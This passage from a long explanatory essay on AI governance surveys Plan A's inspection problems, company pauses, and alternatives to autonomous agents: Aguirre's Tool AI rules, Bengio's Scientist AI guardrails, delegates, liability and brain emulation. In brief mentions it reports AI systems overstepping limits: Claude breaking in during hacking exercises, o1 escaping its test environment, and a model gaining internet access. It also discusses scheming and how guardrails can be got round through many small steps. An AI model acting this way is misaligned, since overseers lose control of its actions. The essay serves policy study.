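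The same critic's main complaint is that Plan A gives the two governments no procedure for settling disagreements before they start destroying things. The critic asks, "Is the plan to have a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis?" One of the scenario's authors replied that they had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better proposal, but that even an unstructured deal would improve on the present. That is probably true of a deal already in force, but governments deciding whether to sign it would still want to know how the first dispute would be resolved.

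China might not want a deal. It leads in batteries, industrial robots and electricity production, and its leaders may not believe that being eight months behind in AI threatens them. One reply is that the side that is behind usually has more reason to want an agreement, so the United States would become more eager for one if China caught up. This argument is stronger when the gap is large, because when it is small both sides might expect to win.

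Inspection could also turn into surveillance. The critic calculates from the scenario's limits that only 100,000 chips worldwide would run AI with a firm guarantee that nobody keeps customers' data, while up to 100 billion would run it without one. The author thinks Plan A could work with far more private use, and that governments would find it easier to spy on people if one country or company were dominant.

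Finally, somebody has to interpret what the inspectors find. An official might see a discrepancy in a data centre's records and decide it was an accounting error because the alternative would mean a crisis. Plan A describes failures in which monitoring often works, but regulators defer to companies or leaders approve safety arguments they want to believe. The threat of destruction discourages deliberate cheating, but it doesn't make people read ambiguous evidence honestly and gives them another reason not to raise the alarm. Amodei's agency would face the same difficulty each time it considered blocking a model. A fixed limit on training leaves less room for wishful thinking, though officials would still have to decide which research to ban.

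### What governments and companies have done so far

The United States and China have taken one small step together by setting up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei applauds. It would help them respond to an emergency, but it doesn't limit what anyone can build. Before Xi met President Trump in September 2026, the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported that fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of their agenda. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the two governments to define urgent safety concerns and share research. The White House has also issued an Accord on Super Intelligence, which Amodei says recommends that the whole industry take steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

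OpenAI has paused some of its work twice. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* that the company announced a two-week pause in August of some reinforcement learning, training that rewards successful behaviour. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the changes that followed, including training without live internet access and a system that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

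Anthropic began working with embedded evaluators after Amodei's September essay. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company had delayed its next pretraining run until January. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay. Anthropic is also holding back general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

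These pauses show that a leading company can stop frontier training at short notice and survive. They are weak evidence that companies would pause for long, because each company chose its own terms and kept the right to resume at any time.

On 9 November, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories included France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). They promised to share warnings about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". They accepted no deadlines and no common limit on risk, so a company could keep every promise without slowing down.

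Two weeks later, Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026) reported that UN Secretary-General António Guterres had asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. If they met his deadline, they would have about a year to put the framework into practice before the end of 2028. Kokotajlo thinks there is about an even chance that AI research will be fully automated by then, and the deal in his own scenario comes in 2029.

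## Can people have the benefits without superintelligent agents?

People would accept a slowdown more easily if they could have most of AI's benefits without the systems it would delay. Several researchers have proposed AI that would speed up medical progress or protect computers while people kept making the decisions. Another idea is to improve people's own abilities until they can keep up with AI.

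### Leaving out one of three properties

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, argues that AI is most dangerous when it combines autonomy, generality and intelligence. An autonomous AI carries out long tasks without much supervision, a general one handles many kinds of task, and an intelligent one performs as well as human experts. An AI with all three could replace people wholesale, and a superhuman one would be too fast and complex for anyone to direct. Aguirre compares a person in charge of such an AI to a fern in charge of General Motors, since neither could exercise control even with full formal authority.

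He would instead build "Tool AI", which lacks at least one of these properties. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is expert but narrow. A self-driving car acts by itself but can only drive. A system with general expertise could be passive, answering questions and leaving every action to people. Engineers could combine such tools into larger systems, if people could follow how they worked together.

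His rules become stricter as a system gains more of the properties:

| System | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| Weak in all three | No requirements | No requirements |
| Strong in one | No requirements | Depends on the risk and use |
| Strong in two | Registration | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| Strong in all three | Government approval of a safety plan | Guarantee that the risk of major harm is below a set limit, and an off switch nobody can remove |
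| Above either computing limit | Prohibited | Prohibited |

The computing limits are 10^27 operations in total for training and 10^20 operations a second for running a system. That speed requires roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which would reach the training limit in about four months. Countries could raise the limits by agreement, but would need a treaty to enforce them on one another.

Aguirre expects the limits on computing power to prevent runaway progress to superintelligence, but not to stop every AI that could badly disrupt society, so he also proposes liability rules. American law normally makes a company pay for harm only if it was at fault. Aguirre would make the developer of a highly intelligent, general and autonomous AI pay for harm even if it had been careful, and everyone responsible for the system would share the liability. Executives could be personally liable for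 gross negligence, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. The ordinary rule would apply if the developer showed that its AI was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable, or that it used no more than about a tenth of the permitted computing power.

Many of the tools already exist, but few of the rules do. The European Union's AI Act also sorts systems by risk, but Aguirre points out that it doesn't prohibit developing superintelligence. Limits on computing power would also weaken over time. He cites a study of image recognition in which the computing power needed for a given performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that rate, 10^27 operations today could achieve what would have taken about five times as many when he published the essay in March 2025.

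Aguirre thought people could probably manage tools about as powerful as the best systems of early 2025. Many of today's agents are far stronger and seem to have all three properties, so his rules would now apply to products that companies already sell. Those companies would have to guarantee that the risk was low, but METR doesn't think Anthropic's evidence can even confidently rule out misalignment.

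Aguirre would let people build more independent AI later, or even let machines run the world, if scientists understood AI deeply and people agreed to it after a worldwide discussion.

### An AI that predicts but has no goals

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, hopes to make AI highly intelligent without giving it any goals. He founded the nonprofit LawZero to develop such a system, which he calls Scientist AI. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue that unwanted goals come from two parts of ordinary training. Models first learn to imitate people, who have goals, and then learn to give answers that people reward.

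Scientist AI would learn from the same kinds of text differently. Software would first relabel the text, so that a web page calling a drug harmless would be recorded as showing that its author wrote this, not that the drug is harmless. Only things like measurements, proofs and completed calculations would count as established facts. The AI would then estimate how likely the drug was to be harmless, treating its harmlessness as one possible explanation for what the author wrote. A component called the explainer would suggest intermediate hypotheses, and another, the predictor, would assign each a probability, so that people could inspect the reasoning.

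Scientist AI's training would never reward a prediction for its effects on the world. If developers rewarded an AI whenever its published forecasts came true, it might learn to cause a shortage by predicting one. Scientist AI would train on a fixed set of data, so it couldn't be rewarded for making its own predictions come true.

A separate guardrail would compare the chance of harm if the system answered with the chance if it did not answer. Suppose the predictor estimates these at 0.5% and 0.1%. Answering would raise the odds of harm about fivefold, so a guardrail that blocked any answer that doubled the odds would block this one. But ten answers that each raised the odds by 50% would all pass, and together they could raise a 0.1% risk to about 5.5%. Bengio and colleagues therefore say developers must check the total risk as well as the risk from each answer.

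They also prove a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

Here *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any given level of inaccuracy before training, and *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million.

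Bengio and colleagues expect *R* to be tiny because serious harm would usually require many coordinated errors. In their example, a predictor supervises a mental-health chatbot, and disaster happens only if it misjudges 100 messages to each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors would make any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. But one hidden flaw could cause all the errors, and if one predictor in 1,000 had that flaw, *R* would be at least one in 1,000. The theorem doesn't assume independence, but Bengio and colleagues admit that nobody can directly calculate *C* or *R* in practice. Testers could show that an estimate of *R* was too low, but failing to find dangerous predictors wouldn't prove the estimate right.

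The argument also does not cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or agents that someone builds around the predictor. Officials could still hand decisions over to AI by always following an honest predictor's estimates.

LawZero has published papers but has no working product. It has specified what the relabelling software must do but has not completed a method for doing it. *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) reports that LawZero had about 40 staff in July. In September, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany had committed up to C$300 million. The money will pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and computing power in Canada, according to *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Riehl, 2026). LawZero plans to demonstrate its first products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI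 in check?* It will start with a guardrail that monitors other companies' models, such as Claude and Gemini, and blocks actions that seem too risky.

### Delegates that act only on request

People could give an AI delegate a complicated task and let it decide how to do it, but it would have no lasting aims beyond the tasks they gave it. If a user asked it to book a cheap flight, it would understand that she probably doesn't want to land at three in the morning. It wouldn't cancel her gym membership to save her more money, or stop her from taking a foolish trip. It could refuse to break the law, but it would never do something she had forbidden.

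Developers could reward a delegate for following many kinds of instruction and penalise it for taking actions nobody requested, even helpful ones. Users could report when it did more than they asked, and developers could use those reports to train the next version.

However, training might create lasting aims by accident. Suppose an AI learns to follow instructions in a virtual world full of traps. If it avoids traps only to finish its tasks, it earns the same reward as an AI that values survival in itself. Developers could discourage the survival aim by sometimes telling the AI to walk into a trap and rewarding it for obeying, but they would have to anticipate every other unwanted aim as well.

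Today's coding agents are the closest thing to delegates. They normally start work when somebody asks, but they don't reliably stay within the task, as Claude's break-ins during the hacking exercises of 2026 showed. An AI can go beyond its task without having any lasting aims.

### Where does a tool lose to an agent?

Good measurements of the gap between tools and agents are hard to find, but it should depend on how much of a job has to wait for people. Suppose that a new drug takes four years of laboratory research and six years of clinical trials. A tool makes researchers four times faster, while an agent that runs the laboratory by itself is 20 times faster:

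| Who does the research | Research | Trials | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 4 years | 6 years | 10 years |
| People with a tool | 1 year | 6 years | 7 years |
| An agent | 0.2 years | 6 years | 6.2 years |

The agent delivers the drug about ten months sooner, but the tool saves nearly 80% as much time. The agent's advantage would be larger if one laboratory could run hundreds of agents on different diseases, since a tool can't help with more projects than people have time to direct.

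LawZero (2025) lists drug discovery among the possible uses of Scientist AI, which could suggest how a disease works and predict which molecules would be toxic. Chemists would still have to make and test the candidate drugs. An AI delegate could also order the materials and operate the laboratory's robots.

Aguirre calls slower cures "a real cost", but says people can wait until AGI is safe and "almost everyone" will still benefit. That is true if the wait is short, but becomes less true if it lasts for decades, because 62 million people die each year.

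Waiting for people does much more harm in network defence. In the OpenAI case described earlier, stopping the agent took more than two and a half hours. Suppose an attacker's program doubles the number of computers it controls every 15 minutes. After the same delay, it would have spread from one computer to more than 1,000. Software that disconnected the first computer within a minute could prevent nearly all of that spread.

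That software can be fast without being general. People could decide in advance which computers it may disconnect, and reconnect them if it made a mistake. Other tools could find weaknesses before an attack, when people have time to check the repairs. But a defender needs judgement as well as speed against an attacker that keeps inventing new methods. A delegate might have both, but it could attack innocent people's computers if it misunderstood its task.

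Scientist AI could help detect such an attack, but its guardrail is based on the assumption that staying silent is the safe choice. During an attack, doing nothing may be the most dangerous option. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that these cases need a separate analysis and a cautious action to fall back on.

### Would tools stay tools?

Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that agents will have an economic advantage because they are by definition better at taking actions. Companies seem to agree, and Fortune (2026) quotes Bengio as saying they are investing in agents because "that's where they can make the fast buck".

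A tool might even recommend being turned into an agent. *Tools want to become agents* describes asking an AI for the best plan to achieve a goal. Since the AI may be its owner's most useful resource, the best plan may be to use it as an agent. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that engineers can't make an AI docile just by wanting it to be, because training AIs to be more effective tends to make them more driven. For example, OpenAI's o1 broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test.

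Developers can also deliberately turn a tool into an agent, using a simple program that repeatedly asks it what to do next and carries out the answer. Bengio and colleagues say their guarantees wouldn't prevent this. In *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero describes agentic extensions as part of its current research. Aguirre concedes that any very general and capable AI may be easy to make autonomous. He suggests training such models to be poor at planning ahead, or to avoid answering questions about what to do.

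His main answer is to make agents less profitable. Suppose a company would earn $1 billion a year more from an agent than from a tool, but the agent has a 2% chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm. The expected harm is $2 billion a year. If victims can prove fault in only one case in ten, the company expects to pay $200 million a year, so it sells the agent. If it must pay for all the harm, it expects to earn more from the tool.

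But a company worth $30 billion can't pay $100 billion, so its expected bill is at most $600 million a year and the agent is profitable again. Personal liability for executives would help, and so would Aguirre's proposal to let courts halt dangerous work before it causes harm. He agrees that liability is ultimately the wrong way to prevent large disasters, and wants licensing as well. Insurers may also add some pressure, since Patriquin reports that major insurance companies have balked at covering losses caused by AI.

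### Improving people instead

People could also try to think as fast as AI. Whole brain emulation would copy a person's brain into software in enough detail for the copy to think as that person does. Emulated people could judge the work that others can't check, so no one would have to trust an AI's judgement. At 50 times human speed, each could do ten years of thinking in about ten weeks.

Nobody has emulated a human brain. In their roadmap, Greenblatt and Larsen very tentatively estimate that doing so would take three to five years, assuming powerful AIs, vast funding and perhaps the use of government powers to speed up the project. No company with a lead of a year or less could wait that long. Plan A's long pause might allow enough time.

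Developers could first use closely controlled AIs to learn how to prevent scheming, then have AIs that don't scheme do most of the brain research. Those AIs would need less wisdom than AIs running a government or a safety programme. The roadmap also lists greatly increasing adults' intelligence by biological means as an even more speculative option. Enhancing embryos would be too slow for a crisis in the next few years, because the children would need about two decades to grow up.

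Emulation would still concentrate power in whoever controlled the computers. A company that could run a million fast copies of one loyal employee would have much of the power that people fear obedient AI would give to whoever controls it. To avoid this, governments would have to require that many different people be emulated and stop any one company from controlling all of them.
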